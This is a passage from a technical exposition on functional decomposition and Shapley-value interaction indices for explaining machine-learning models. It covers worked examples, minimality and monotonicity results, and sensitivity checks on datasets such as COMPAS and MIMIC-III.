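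The negative single values do not mean that any input lowers the output, since none does. They correct for pair values that add up to too much. They can also change sign with the reporting order. The n-Shapley value of x1 alone is 1/4 at order 1, −1/4 at order 2, and 0 at orders 3 and 4. At order 4 the four-way interaction is 1 and everything else is 0, so the report is the decomposition itself. (Programmers should avoid the closed-form coefficient printed in Bordt and von Luxburg's sixth theorem, which gives 1/12 here instead of −1/4. Their definition is correct.)

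Dhamdhere and colleagues object to this kind of correction. In their example, x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1·x2·x3, they expect each main effect to be 1 and the three pairs to share c, which is what the Shapley-Taylor index gives. Subtracting half of the Shapley interaction values from the Shapley value, as n-Shapley does, gives a main effect of 1 − c/6, which is negative when c is above 6. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print 1 − c/3, which does not follow from their definition.) This difference is a good reason to prefer Shapley-Taylor when readers will interpret the single values as main effects.

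### Why the pair values differ

Suppose each input outside the pair is known independently with probability p. In the four-way example, the pair's average mixed difference is then p², the chance that both other inputs are known. The rules give different values because each averages this quantity over p with its own weights. The same formula applies to other models, with their average mixed difference in place of p².

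An example from Tsai and colleagues shows how the weights can affect an index. Up to eleven people can work on a task. One person alone earns nothing, and a group of two or more earns 1 per person minus 0.1 for every pair in the group. The mixed difference of two people is +1.9 if nobody else is working, −1.1 if one other person is, and −0.1 if two or more are. The last two columns of the table refer to this example.

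| Rule for pairs | Weight on p | Pair value, four-way example | Weight on nobody else working | Pair value, eleven people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index, n-Shapley | Equal for all p | 1/3 | 10% | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2·(1 − p) | 1/6 | 18% | +0.10 |
| Faith-Shap | 6·p·(1 − p) | 0.30 | 4.5% | −0.09 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | p = ½ only | 1/4 | 0.2% | −0.11 |

All the rules start from the same dividends, but their results differ on whether two people help or hinder each other. Shapley-Taylor puts the most weight on situations close to the reference, where few other inputs are known. Faith-Shap and the Banzhaf index put most of their weight on situations where about half are known.

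Tsai and colleagues consider −0.1 the intuitive answer because every pair subtracts that much. This is sensible for a manager who already has several people working. But for someone deciding whether to send the first two, the relevant interaction is +1.9, so a rule that gives it almost no weight is a poor guide.

A pair value of zero can also come from cancellation. For example, suppose a lender approves anyone with at least two of three documents. The mixed difference for any two documents is +1 if the applicant lacks the third and −1 if the applicant has it. The Shapley interaction index, Faith-Shap and the Banzhaf index all weight the two cases equally and give 0. At order 2, n-Shapley and Faith-Shap therefore represent the rule as purely additive, with 1/3 for each document. Shapley-Taylor assigns 1/3 to each pair and 0 to each single document. Dhamdhere and colleagues treat the zeros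 as a defect of the Shapley interaction index. The zeros are correct averages, but an analyst who reads them as "no interaction" would misunderstand the rule.

The amount of computation required may also influence the choice of index. Tsai and colleagues counted how many model evaluations they needed to estimate the pair values to a fixed accuracy. For a language model that judged 15-word excerpts from film reviews, Faith-Shap needed 887 evaluations, Shapley-Taylor 2,781 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. Part of the difference may be due to the estimators, since Tsai and colleagues used penalized regression for Faith-Shap and random orderings for the other two.

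For tree ensembles, Wettenstein and colleagues compute the Shapley interaction index directly from the average over p. They evaluate the average mixed difference at eight fixed values of p and combine the results, which was accurate to machine precision in their tests. On a CPU, their method computed pairwise interactions 3.8 to 58 times as fast as the earlier algorithm, and XGBoost's developers have merged it into the library. But the method uses path-dependent SHAP, so its results still depend on the order in which a tree tests its inputs.

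### When the summary returns the components

The choice of rule matters only if the model has components above the reporting order. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all return the components of the marginal decomposition if the analyst reports terms at least up to the model's highest interaction order. So ordinary marginal Shapley values recover the centred curves of a GAM without interactions, however strongly its inputs are correlated.

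All three rules report a component plus a weighted sum of the components above the reporting order, so they return the component itself if there are no higher ones. It remains to show that the marginal decomposition creates none. Suppose the model is a sum of terms g_T with few inputs each, and let S be a set larger than any T. For each T, S contains an input i that g_T does not use, so fixing x_i does not change the marginal average of g_T. The dividend of S is an alternating sum over subsets of S, so for each g_T, adding i to a subset changes only the sign of its contribution. The contributions therefore cancel in pairs, and the dividend is zero.

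Bordt and von Luxburg tested the result with a GAM trained on US census data to predict long commutes. They used the default version of Kernel SHAP, which only approximates Shapley values, and the values fell almost exactly on the GAM's curve. The agreement may be less obvious with a GA2M, because the theorem gives the marginal components and the GA2M's stored curves may follow a different constraint.

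The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices do not have this property for single inputs. For the running function at (1, 1), both give x1 a value of 2, although its component is 1 and the report can list the interaction separately.

With the conditional value function, the proof fails if the inputs are correlated, because learning x_i can change the average of a term that does not use it. Take x1 + x2 with standard normal inputs and a correlation of 0.3. As shown earlier, the conditional components are 1.3·x1, 1.3·x2 and a spurious interaction of −0.3·(x1 + x2). Half of the interaction goes to each input, so the Shapley value of x1 is

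1.15·x1 − 0.15·x2.

The model is additive, yet the share of x1 depends on x2. With the marginal value function, the share is just x1.

If the model is x1 alone, the conditional Shapley value of x2, which the model ignores, is 0.15·x2. Switching to another index does not solve this. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) notes that the Shapley-Taylor index assigns zero to ignored inputs when it uses the marginal decomposition, but not when it uses the conditional one. When the inputs are independent, the marginal and conditional value functions are equal, so the recovery theorem covers both.

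### Cancellation and lost detail

Hiabu and colleagues show how a Shapley value can hide an input's effect. For the case (1, −0.7) of the running function, with a correlation of 0.3, the marginal main effect of x1 is 0.4 and the interaction is −0.8. The Shapley value of x1 is the main effect plus half of the interaction, which is zero. The other decompositions of the same prediction give different results.

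| Decomposition | Main effect of x1 | Half of the interaction | Shapley value of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 1 | −0.70 | 0.30 |
| Marginal | 0.4 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1.3 | −0.89 | 0.41 |
| Generalized | 1 | −0.86 | 0.14 |

When an input changes, its Shapley value can also move in the opposite direction from the prediction. If x1 rises from 1 to 2 while x2 stays at −0.7, the prediction falls from −1.1 to −1.5, but the marginal Shapley value of x1 rises from 0 to 0.3. This happens because the Shapley value of x1 includes only half of the interaction, while the change in the prediction includes all of it. Someone who wants to know how changing an input would affect the prediction should therefore query the model rather than rely on a Shapley value.

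Plotting Shapley values for many cases gives some warning of this. The marginal Shapley value of x1 is x1 + x1·x2 − 0.3, so cases with the same x1 but different x2 appear at different heights. Bordt and von Luxburg plotted the values for age in a model that predicts income from ten inputs. The points were scattered at order 1 and approached a single curve as the reporting order increased to ten. For marginal values, vertical scatter is a sign of interactions but does not show which inputs are involved.

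Cancellation also affects global importance scores, which usually average the absolute Shapley value over the data. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each component before dividing it among its inputs. For the running function with uncorrelated standard normal inputs, this gives x1 a score of 1.43, while the usual score is 0.93, so cancellation lowers the usual score by about a third. They also suggest scoring main effects and interactions separately. In their model of bicycle rentals, the working-day input had interactions but no main effect, because working days shifted rentals towards the morning and away from noon and night. These scores are informative but, as Hiabu and colleagues acknowledge, lack a theoretical justification.

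Reporting pairs reduces the loss without removing it. The four-way product has n-Shapley values of −1/4 and 1/3 at order 2. A function without any higher-order interactions,

−¼·(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4) + ⅓·(the sum of all six pairwise products),

has exactly the same report at (1, 1, 1, 1), by the recovery theorem. If one input changes to 0, the product returns 0 and this function returns ¼. If only one input equals 1, they return 0 and −¼.

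Decompositions can also differ when their summaries are equal. For the lender's applicant with a job and a clean record, the interaction is 0.4 in the marginal decomposition, −0.2 in the conditional one and 0.1 in the generalized one. Each input's Shapley value is 0.3 in all three, because the constant is always 0.4 and the two inputs are symmetric.

### How much interaction classifiers contain

Whether these losses matter in practice depends on how much of a model lies in its high-order components. Bordt and von Luxburg measure this with the average degree of interaction, which is the average order of the components, weighted by each component's mean absolute value over the data. Without the constant, a GAM with no interactions has degree 1 and a pure four-way interaction has degree 4.

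They used the marginal decomposition to compare four kinds of classifier: GAMs without interactions, boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar training cases. The four datasets had at most ten inputs each. The average degree varied widely between classifiers, but those with a higher degree were not reliably more accurate. The GAMs were fairly accurate on all four datasets, although on the more complex ones some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. The nearest-neighbour classifiers had very high degrees and tended to be less accurate than the GAMs.

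A low-order report can therefore leave out much of what some ordinary classifiers do, but those classifiers may still be explainable without a decomposition. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that one can explain a nearest-neighbour prediction by listing the similar cases behind it.

The average degree depends on the reference and the output scale as well as the model. For the running function at (1, 1), again without the constant, it is 1.5 with baseline (0, 0), 2 with (−½, −½) and 1.67 with (−1, −1). A logistic GAM has degree 1 in log-odds but generally a higher degree in probability. Comparing classifiers fairly therefore requires using the same reference and scale.

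Sampling error can also raise the measured degree, as the checkerboard example suggests. Bordt and von Luxburg estimated the components of a nearest-neighbour classifier at one case with 500, 5,000 and 133,549 background rows. The largest main effect changed little (0.236, 0.248 and 0.251), but one four-way interaction went from 0.0045 to −0.0030 and then −0.0049. Errors this small can add up, because with ten inputs 848 of the 1,023 non-constant components have order four or higher, and taking absolute values prevents their errors from cancelling. An analyst should therefore increase the number of background rows until the average degree stops changing.

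## Finding the conclusions that hold under every choice

In earlier tables, the running example x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2 had main effects that rose, fell or stayed flat, and its interaction accounted for 4% to 100% of the variance. But some conclusions hold in every decomposition, or at least for every baseline and distribution. An analyst can prove some of these from a few model outputs, without computing any components.

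### Four outputs that prove an interaction

The mixed difference in x1 and x2 is

f(a1, a2) − f(a1, b2) − f(b1, a2) + f(b1, b2),

where any other inputs stay fixed. A component that does not contain x2 has the same value at (a1, a2) as at (a1, b2), and the same value at (b1, a2) as at (b1, b2), so it cancels. A component without x1 cancels in the same way. Only components that contain both inputs can contribute.

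With two inputs, f12 is the only such component, so it has the same mixed difference as f in every decomposition. For the running function this is 2·(a1 − b1)·(a2 − b2). For AND, the mixed difference over the four corners is 1. In each row of the earlier interaction tables, the sum of the two outer values minus the sum of the two middle ones is 1, even though the tables look very different.

| Decomposition of AND | Interaction at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) |
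|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Version with OR's table reversed | 0, −1, −1, −1 |
| Functional ANOVA, equal weights | 0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.25 |
| Marginal, correlated applicants | 0.4, −0.1, −0.1, 0.4 |
| Conditional, correlated applicants | 0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.2 |
| Generalized, correlated applicants | 0.1, −0.4, −0.4, 0.1 |

This also shows exactly how far two valid interaction terms can differ. Let D be the difference between them. Its mixed difference is zero everywhere, so for any fixed b1 and b2

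D(x1, x2) = D(x1, b2) + D(b1, x2) − D(b1, b2).

The right side is a function of x1 plus a function of x2. With two inputs, the analyst can therefore change the interaction only by adding or subtracting single-input functions.

The mixed difference also limits how small the interaction can be. It is calculated by adding and subtracting four values of f12, so at least one of them must be at least a quarter of the mixed difference in absolute value. Every decomposition of AND therefore has an interaction of at least 0.25 in absolute value in some cell, and the equal-weights row reaches this minimum.

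Experimenters often measure this quantity directly. *Representable but Unlearned* (Khodagholi and Yousefi, 2026) studies chemical modifications to siRNA, short double-stranded RNA that can silence a gene. It compares four conditions: no modification, a modification to one strand, a modification to the other, and both together. The mixed difference of the four responses measures the departure from additivity and can be computed without choosing a reference distribution.

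With three or more inputs, the mixed difference does not determine f12, because components such as f123 also contribute. For the earlier lender that requires at least two of three documents, the mixed difference in the first two is +1 without the third and −1 with it. The pairwise component is therefore +1 where both documents are present if the baseline is no documents, and −1 where both are missing if the baseline is all three. In the functional ANOVA with equal weights, it is zero everywhere, and the three-way component contains all of the interaction. Both the sign of f12 and whether it is nonzero therefore depend on the reference. But a single nonzero mixed difference is enough to prove that every decomposition has some nonzero component containing both documents.

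### Interactions that no reference can create

The minimality theorem of Kuo and colleagues concerns decompositions that remove inputs one at a time by freezing or averaging. If f equals some sum in which no term contains all the inputs in a set Z, then none of these decompositions has a nonzero component that contains Z, whichever reference the analyst chooses.

The proof uses the operators P_j from the projection formula, where P_j removes x_j. We can also obtain the component f_S from f by applying P_j for every input x_j outside S and replacing the current function h with h − P_j h for every x_j inside S. With two inputs this gives f12 = f − P1 f − P2 f + P1P2 f, as before.

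Now let S contain Z, and apply these steps to each term g of the sum without Z. Each g lacks at least one input j in Z, so removing x_j leaves g unchanged and g − P_j g = 0. The steps can be applied in any order, so we can apply this one first, and the others then act on zero. Every term therefore contributes zero, so f_S = 0.

For example, x1·x2 + x3 never has an interaction that involves x3. The theorem also implies that if two inputs appear together in a component under one reference, they appear together in some component under every other reference, and that the highest interaction order is the same for all references. An analyst who only wants to know which inputs interact can therefore use any convenient reference, but has to look at the components over the whole input range, because a component that is zero for one case may be nonzero for another.

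The marginal decomposition needs a further step when the inputs are correlated, because it averages over the left-out inputs jointly rather than one at a time. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) supply this step in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*. The marginal decomposition is an average of baseline decompositions, so a component that is zero for every baseline is also zero in the marginal decomposition.

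They use this result to interpret disagreements between explanation methods. Partial dependence leaves out interactions, Shapley values include a fraction of each, and their version of permutation importance, which replaces the input with random values from the data, includes each in full. If the model has no interactions, all three methods agree, so a disagreement proves that it has at least one.

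One version of the toy model returns x2 if x1 is positive and x3 otherwise, with all inputs independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The importance of x1, measured as a mean square, is 0 from partial dependence, 1/24 from Shapley values and 1/6 from permutation. An analyst may not know which number to report, but can safely say that x1 interacts with at least one other input.

For the generalized functional ANOVA, minimality follows from uniqueness. If f is again a sum in which no term contains Z, then decomposing each term as a function of its own inputs and adding the results gives a decomposition of f that satisfies hierarchical orthogonality and has no component containing Z. Under the density condition that Ferrere and colleagues use, only one decomposition of f satisfies hierarchical orthogonality, so this one must be the generalized functional ANOVA.

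Bénard proves a similar result for the version of this decomposition that TreeHFD estimates. The theorem requires every tree to split into the simpler terms, which is stricter than requiring only that the whole ensemble does, because interactions in two trees can cancel.

The conditional decomposition has no such guarantee, as its spurious interaction in a linear model showed. That interaction had a mixed difference of zero, but with three inputs a spurious interaction can have a nonzero one. Let x1 and x2 be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, let x3 equal x1·x2 in 80% of cases and −x1·x2 in the rest, and let the model be f = x3. Knowing x1 and x2 together changes the expected output from 0 to 0.6·x1·x2, while knowing either alone leaves it at 0. The conditional f12 is therefore 0.6·x1·x2, although the model ignores both inputs. The three-way component, −0.6·x1·x2, cancels it.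 To find out whether the model itself has an interaction, the analyst should compute the mixed difference from f, not from a conditional component.

### When the direction of an effect is fixed

Suppose that raising x1 raises f whatever values the other inputs have. The baseline main effect of x1 is f with the other inputs fixed at their baseline values, minus a constant, so it rises with x1 for every baseline. The marginal main effect is an average of such curves, up to a constant, so it also rises. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) notes that most implementations of boosted trees can force an effect to be monotonic, so people who use them can often guarantee that the supposition holds.

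Shapley values have a matching property, which *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls demand monotonicity. If f never falls as x1 rises, the share of x1 should never fall when x1 rises and the other inputs stay the same. Baseline Shapley values satisfy this because each step of the calculation subtracts f at the baseline value b1 from f at x1, with the other inputs equal in both terms. Raising x1 cannot lower this difference. Marginal Shapley values average baseline Shapley values over several baselines, so they have the property too.

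Integrated Gradients also uses a baseline, but *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) shows that it can violate demand monotonicity. The method adds up the model's slope in each input along a straight line from the baseline to the case. One example is f = x1·x2/(x1 + x2), with f = 0 at a baseline of zero. If x2 = 1 and x1 rises from 1 to 3, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the Integrated Gradients share of x1 falls from 0.25 to 0.19. The baseline Shapley value of x1 rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

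Conditional averages can reverse the direction of an effect because they compare different cases. For x1 + 3·x2 with standard normal inputs and a correlation of −0.5, the conditional main effect of x1 has slope 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The slope is negative because cases with a higher x1 tend to have a lower x2, and x2 has the larger coefficient.

The two influences can also cancel exactly. If x1 is a signal plus noise and x2 is the same noise, the model x1 − x2 recovers the signal. Because x2 carries no information about the signal, its conditional main effect is flat even though the model subtracts x2. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the same flat curve for a classifier that relies on one.

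The generalized functional ANOVA doesn't preserve the direction either. Let x1 be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let x2 be a binary variable that equals 1 with probability 20%, 80% and 50% when x1 is 0, 1 and 2 respectively. The model returns 0.1·x1, plus 1 if x1 = 2 and x2 = 1. Every combination of x1 and x2 occurs, and raising x1 always raises the output.

| Main effect of x1 | Change from 0 to 1 | Change from 1 to 2 |
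|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +0.10 | +0.60 |
| Generalized | −0.16 | +0.73 |

The generalized main effects form the best additive approximation, which must give x2 the same effect at every value of x1. That effect is 0.44, although x2 matters only when x1 = 2. Most cases with x1 = 1 have x2 = 1, so the curve for x1 dips there to keep the approximation from predicting too high a value for them. Such a dip can't occur with two binary inputs, because the generalized step is then a weighted average of the model's steps at x2 = 0 and x2 = 1.

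If an input has no interactions, the whole shape of its main effect is fixed. When f is g(x1) plus a function of the other inputs, every baseline, marginal and generalized main effect of x1 equals g up to a vertical shift. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* derives the same agreement for Shapley values, partial dependence and individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show the output for one case as a single input varies. Apley and Zhu showed that ALE also recovers g, and *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) builds on their result.

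A method that forces the main effects to be uncorrelated does not have this guarantee. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) points out that such a method cannot return x1 and x2 as the main effects of x1 + x2 when the inputs are correlated.

### Reporting a range when the answer varies

If x1 interacts with other inputs, the size and shape of its main effect depend on the reference. The sign does too, unless raising x1 always moves f in the same direction. If raising x1 from b1 to a1 raises f at one setting of the other inputs and lowers it at another, using those settings as baselines gives main effects with opposite signs. The interaction's share of the variance and the ranking of the inputs also generally depend on the reference.

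An analyst can often say how much an effect varies with the choice of baseline or distribution. For the change in the first input's main effect from b1 to a1, each baseline gives the difference f(a1, …) − f(b1, …) at its own values of the other inputs, and a distribution gives an average of these differences. The smallest and largest differences therefore bound the change for every baseline and every marginal decomposition, whether or not the inputs are correlated. In practice, the analyst draws one ICE curve per case and reads off the change from b1 to a1 on each. The smallest and largest of these changes bound the result for any population made up of those cases, in any proportions.

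The next table applies this to the running function, with references from two regions. The variance shares come from a functional ANOVA with independent inputs.

| Quantity | Inputs between 0 and 1 | Inputs between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in x1's main effect from 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | −1 to 3 |
| Mixed difference over the corners (0,0) to (1,1) | 2 | 2 |
| Interaction's share of the variance | 0% to 14% | 0% to 100% |
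| Input with the steeper main effect | Either | Either |

In the smaller region, the analyst can report that x1 raises the output by between 1 and 3 and that main effects account for at least six sevenths (about 86%) of the variance. The interaction's share is largest, at one seventh, when each input equals 1 with probability ¼ and 0 otherwise. Neither the range for x1 nor the bound on main effects holds in the larger region. Both regions include the baseline (0, 1), which gives x1 a slope of 3 and x2 a slope of 1, and the baseline (1, 0), which swaps them, so the report should not rank the inputs.

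How meaningful the range is depends on the set of references. A single unusual reference can widen it, and with normal inputs the running function has no finite range. In such cases, reporting the average and the spread would be more informative. If x2 is standard normal, raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 on average. The middle 80% of changes lie between −1.6 and 3.6, and the output decreases for 31% of baselines. These percentages describe individual baselines in one population, so the average in a different population can still fall outside this interval.

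When a range includes both signs, splitting the cases into groups may be more useful than reporting the range. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses the model 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4, where x2 is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The marginal main effect of x1 is flat overall, but it is 3·x1 among cases with x2 = 1 and −3·x1 among cases with x2 = −1. Splitting therefore replaces a range of slopes from −3 to 3 with two exact slopes. It can also remove a disagreement between marginal and conditional averages. In this model x4 is correlated with x3, so the conditional main effect of x4 includes part of x3's effect, but among cases with the same x3, both averages give 2·x4.

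Laberge and colleagues use a decision tree to find such groups, which are regions where the model is nearly additive. They first compute baseline main effects for 600 sampled cases, using each case as a baseline for all the others. The same numbers would give the ranges described above. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad instead merge interacting inputs into one. Once no interactions remain between the merged groups, the methods they compare agree on a single explanation. The first approach moves the interaction into the rule that defines the regions, and the second moves it into the effect of a merged input, so a report should include that rule or effect too.

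### What the guarantees assume

All of these results assume a fixed output scale. A logistic model can have mixed differences that are zero in log-odds but nonzero in probability, so minimality rules out an interaction only on the scale tested. The direction of an effect is more robust. If raising x1 always raises the log-odds, it also always raises the probability and any other increasing transformation of the log-odds.

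The inputs must also stay fixed, including how the software encodes them. In one of the models that Khodagholi and Yousefi audited, preprocessing merged 165 distinct siRNA conditions into 90. The experiment had 140 independent mixed differences, but the model's predictions could vary in only 72 independent ways. Some interactions had to be equal, though none had to be zero. If two of these had true values of 1 and 2, the model's best prediction would be 1.5 for both. Every decomposition of the model would then give 1.5, even though neither true interaction has that value. Removing the restriction and retraining barely reduced the error on the interactions, and the restored features were still absent from the training data.

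Finally, the proofs combine values from different cases, so the model must be defined for every combination of input values. A trained model usually is, but some of its outputs may be extrapolations. If the analyst considers only combinations that occur, uniqueness can fail, and the generalized decomposition may then no longer be minimal. For example, when x3 always equals x1 XOR x2, the same effect can be written as a main effect of x3 or as an interaction between x1 and x2.

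The mixed difference can still be computed on incomplete data if all four of its points occur. Owen and Prieur give the example of inputs restricted to the triangle where x1 ≤ x2, as safety or cost limits might require. The four points with x1 equal to 0.1 or 0.3 and x2 equal to 0.5 or 0.9 all lie in this triangle. For the running function, their mixed difference is 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is nonzero and so proves the interaction without any extrapolation.

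## Repeating the decomposition under other choices and reporting it

Many audit findings concern the size of an effect, the shape of a curve or the ranking of the inputs, all of which can depend on how the analyst decomposed the model. The analyst can check whether a finding depends on the decomposition by repeating it under other reasonable choices. The fitted model stays the same, so any change in the results comes from the decomposition.

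### Changing one choice at a time

The analyst starts with a complete set of choices, changes one, recomputes the components, and restores the original choice before changing the next. After each run, the analyst records whether any effect changed sign, any curve changed shape or any input changed rank. The table shows the results for the running example f = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, starting from the marginal decomposition with jointly normal inputs that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.3.

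| Change | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x1 − 0.6 | x2 − 0.6 | Starting point |
| Mean of x1 moved to −1 | x1 + 0.4 | −x2 − 0.6 | x2's effect changes sign |
| Standard deviation of x2 doubled | x1 − 1.2 | x2 − 1.2 | x2 outranks x1 by variance |
| Conditional average | 1.3·x1 + 0.6·(x1² − 1) | 1.3·x2 + 0.6·(x2² − 1) | Both curves bend |

Moving the mean of x1 reverses the curve for x2, because that curve is an average over x1. An analyst who looked only at the curve for x1 would miss the change.

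Repeating the original calculation with a new random seed or resampled data helps before changing any choice. The differences between these runs show how much of any later change could be noise.

Changing one choice at a time can miss combined effects. Suppose the correlation is −0.3 instead. The marginal main effect of x1 then has slope 1. Moving the mean of x2 to −0.4 reduces the slope to 0.2, and switching to the conditional average reduces it to 0.7 at x1 = 0. Making both changes turns it negative, at −0.1. If a few extra runs are feasible, the analyst should also combine the changes that had the largest effects on their own.

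In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ only in how they fill in unknown inputs. They applied all eight to the same logistic regressions and boosted trees on five datasets, covering maternal health, credit, home-equity loans, income and fraud. Averaging over the unknown inputs' joint distribution gave similar rankings to averaging over each unknown input separately. The conditional version's rankings differed from both, and the rankings from a baseline of zeros did not match those from any of the versions based on data.

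To keep the computation the same, the researchers trained a neural network to approximate each version. For six versions, the network's top-ranked input matched that of a slower reference calculation in 80% to 90% of cases. They matched in only 63% of cases for the conditional version and 53% for a version whose baselines are artificial cases with a different prediction. Some of the conditional version's departure may therefore be approximation error.

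When two explanations disagree, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, recommend checking the likely causes in order. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output and use the same inputs, then compares their references and value functions, and then measures each method's approximation error against a run with more samples. The analyst should report that the methods themselves disagree only if all of these match.

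### Large changes on real data

Lengerich and colleagues tested how much purification and the weights used for it change the explanations of models trained on real data. They compared uniform weights, the observed frequencies, and Laplace weights, which mix the two. They tested GAMs, GA2Ms and two kinds of boosted trees: trees with a single split, which form a GAM, and trees of depth 2, which add pairwise interactions.

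One dataset concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and that guides bail decisions. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica released records and COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Lengerich and colleagues trained some models to reproduce the scores and others to predict actual reoffending. Many main effects learned directly by boosted trees had the opposite sign from those in the GAMs and in the purified models. The choice of weights also changed the size of the main effects considerably. (Lengerich and colleagues are inconsistent about whether it changed any signs.)

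This is good evidence that an auditor shouldn't read main effects directly from such a model. But boosted trees and a separately trained GAM differ in the model as well as the decomposition, so not every reversal between them is due to non-uniqueness. Comparing the same depth-2 trees before and after purification isolates the effect of the decomposition.

The COMPAS inputs also make uniform weights hard to defend. They include separate indicators for being over 45 and being under 25. If a model has an interaction between these two, uniform weights give a quarter of its table's weight to people who are both over 45 and under 25, while the observed frequencies give them none.

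The second dataset contains median house prices for California districts from the 1990 census. Before purification, the interaction of latitude and longitude in the depth-2 trees placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Lengerich and colleagues trace this pattern to the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas, and purification removed it. The interaction table probably still contained parts of the two main effects, so high values along Los Angeles's latitude and San Francisco's longitude would cross at a point in the ocean.

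If the model predicts a high price for a point in the ocean, it still does after purification, but the latitude and longitude curves now account for more of that price. The purified map is easier to read, but the model's output in the ocean is still an extrapolation.

The third dataset, MIMIC-III, contains laboratory tests and outcomes for intensive-care patients, and the models predicted death during the hospital stay. Purification changed the age curve in the depth-2 trees but barely changed the GA2M's, so the choice of weights hardly mattered for the GA2M. This is probably because the GA2M algorithm fits main effects before interactions and the trees do not.

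But this training order did not keep every curve in the GA2M stable. The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, moved substantially, and an analyst could read the risk near a level of 50 differently depending on the weights used. This input is part of many interactions, which still contained some of its main effect. So an analyst can't test one curve and assume that the others in the same model are equally stable.

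### A simulation that looks different after purification

Purification can also change how researchers interpret an experiment on learning algorithms. Wright, Ziegler and König simulated data to test whether random forests detect interactions between single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), which are one-letter differences in DNA. The forests seemed to do this poorly. Lengerich and colleagues later purified the five formulas behind the simulated data, treating each SNP as absent (0) or present (1) with equal weights.

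The table gives the step in each main effect. The last column is an additional calculation for independent SNPs that are each present in 10% of people.

| Simulated model | Formula | Steps for x1 and x2, equal weights | Interaction size, equal weights | Steps for x1 and x2, each present in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction only | x1·x2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Modifier | x2 + x1·x2 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.1, 1.1 |
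| No interaction | x1 + x2 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| Redundant | x1 + x2 − x1·x2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| Synergistic | x1 + x2 + x1·x2 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.1, 1.1 |

The "interaction only" model does have main effects, and the four models with interactions have interactions of equal size. They differ in their main effects, which are three times as strong in the synergistic model as in the interaction-only one. Lengerich and colleagues therefore conclude, more optimistically, that among interactions of equal strength, the forest tends to find those whose inputs have stronger main effects.

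Their explanation is plausible, but they reinterpreted published results without running a new experiment. It also depends partly on the weights. The interactions remain equal in size at any SNP frequency, but the proportions of the main effects change. With equal weights, the redundant and interaction-only models have the same main effects. At a frequency of 10%, those of the redundant model are nine times as large. A test of the explanation should use the simulation's SNP frequencies.

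### Strong agreement between rankings

Ferrere and colleagues found much less sensitivity when they compared the main effects of the generalized functional ANOVA with Shapley-based explanations. They trained boosted trees and neural networks on five datasets and ranked the inputs by mean absolute contribution. For the trees, they compared the ANOVA ranking with that of path-dependent TreeSHAP. For the networks, they compared it with the rankings from KernelSHAP, which works with any model, and DeepSHAP, which is designed for neural networks. The table gives the Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings.

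| Dataset | Inputs | Trees, TreeSHAP | Network, KernelSHAP | Network, DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 8 | 0.762 | 0.857 | 0.833 |
| California housing | 8 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Census income | 14 | 0.886 | 0.974 | 0.969 |
| Electrical grid | 12 | 0.965 | 0.888 | 0.895 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Mean | | 0.913 | 0.934 | 0.930 |

With eight inputs, a correlation of 0.976 means that only two neighbouring inputs have swapped places in the ranking. The agreement is impressive because the methods differ in how they treat correlation and interactions, and in how they estimate the results.

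The lowest value, 0.762, is due to one input in the bike-sharing data, apparently the day of the week. This input ranks third by TreeSHAP, with 9.9% of the total importance, but seventh by main effect alone, with 1.5%. The rankings probably differ because it affects predictions mainly through interactions, like the working-day input in Hiabu and colleagues' bicycle model.

A rank correlation can exaggerate or hide a disagreement. In the electrical-grid data, all the methods put the same four inputs at the top, the same four in the middle and the same four at the bottom. Only the order within each group differs, and the scores there are close. For the trees trained on the census data, the second input has 6.9% of the importance by main effect but 1.5% by TreeSHAP, although the rank correlation is 0.886. A sensitivity report should therefore list the inputs that moved and give their scores.

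These correlations compare importance over a whole dataset and, as Ferrere and colleagues acknowledge, do not show that the methods explain individual predictions the same way. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods' explanations of the same prediction on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. Some of those methods compute quite different quantities, so the two results do not contradict each other. But agreement on overall importance is weak evidence that the explanation given to one rejected applicant is stable.

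### When to expect agreement

The marginal, conditional and generalized decompositions agree when the inputs are independent. When the model has no interactions, all but the conditional one give main effects of the same shape, even if the inputs are correlated.

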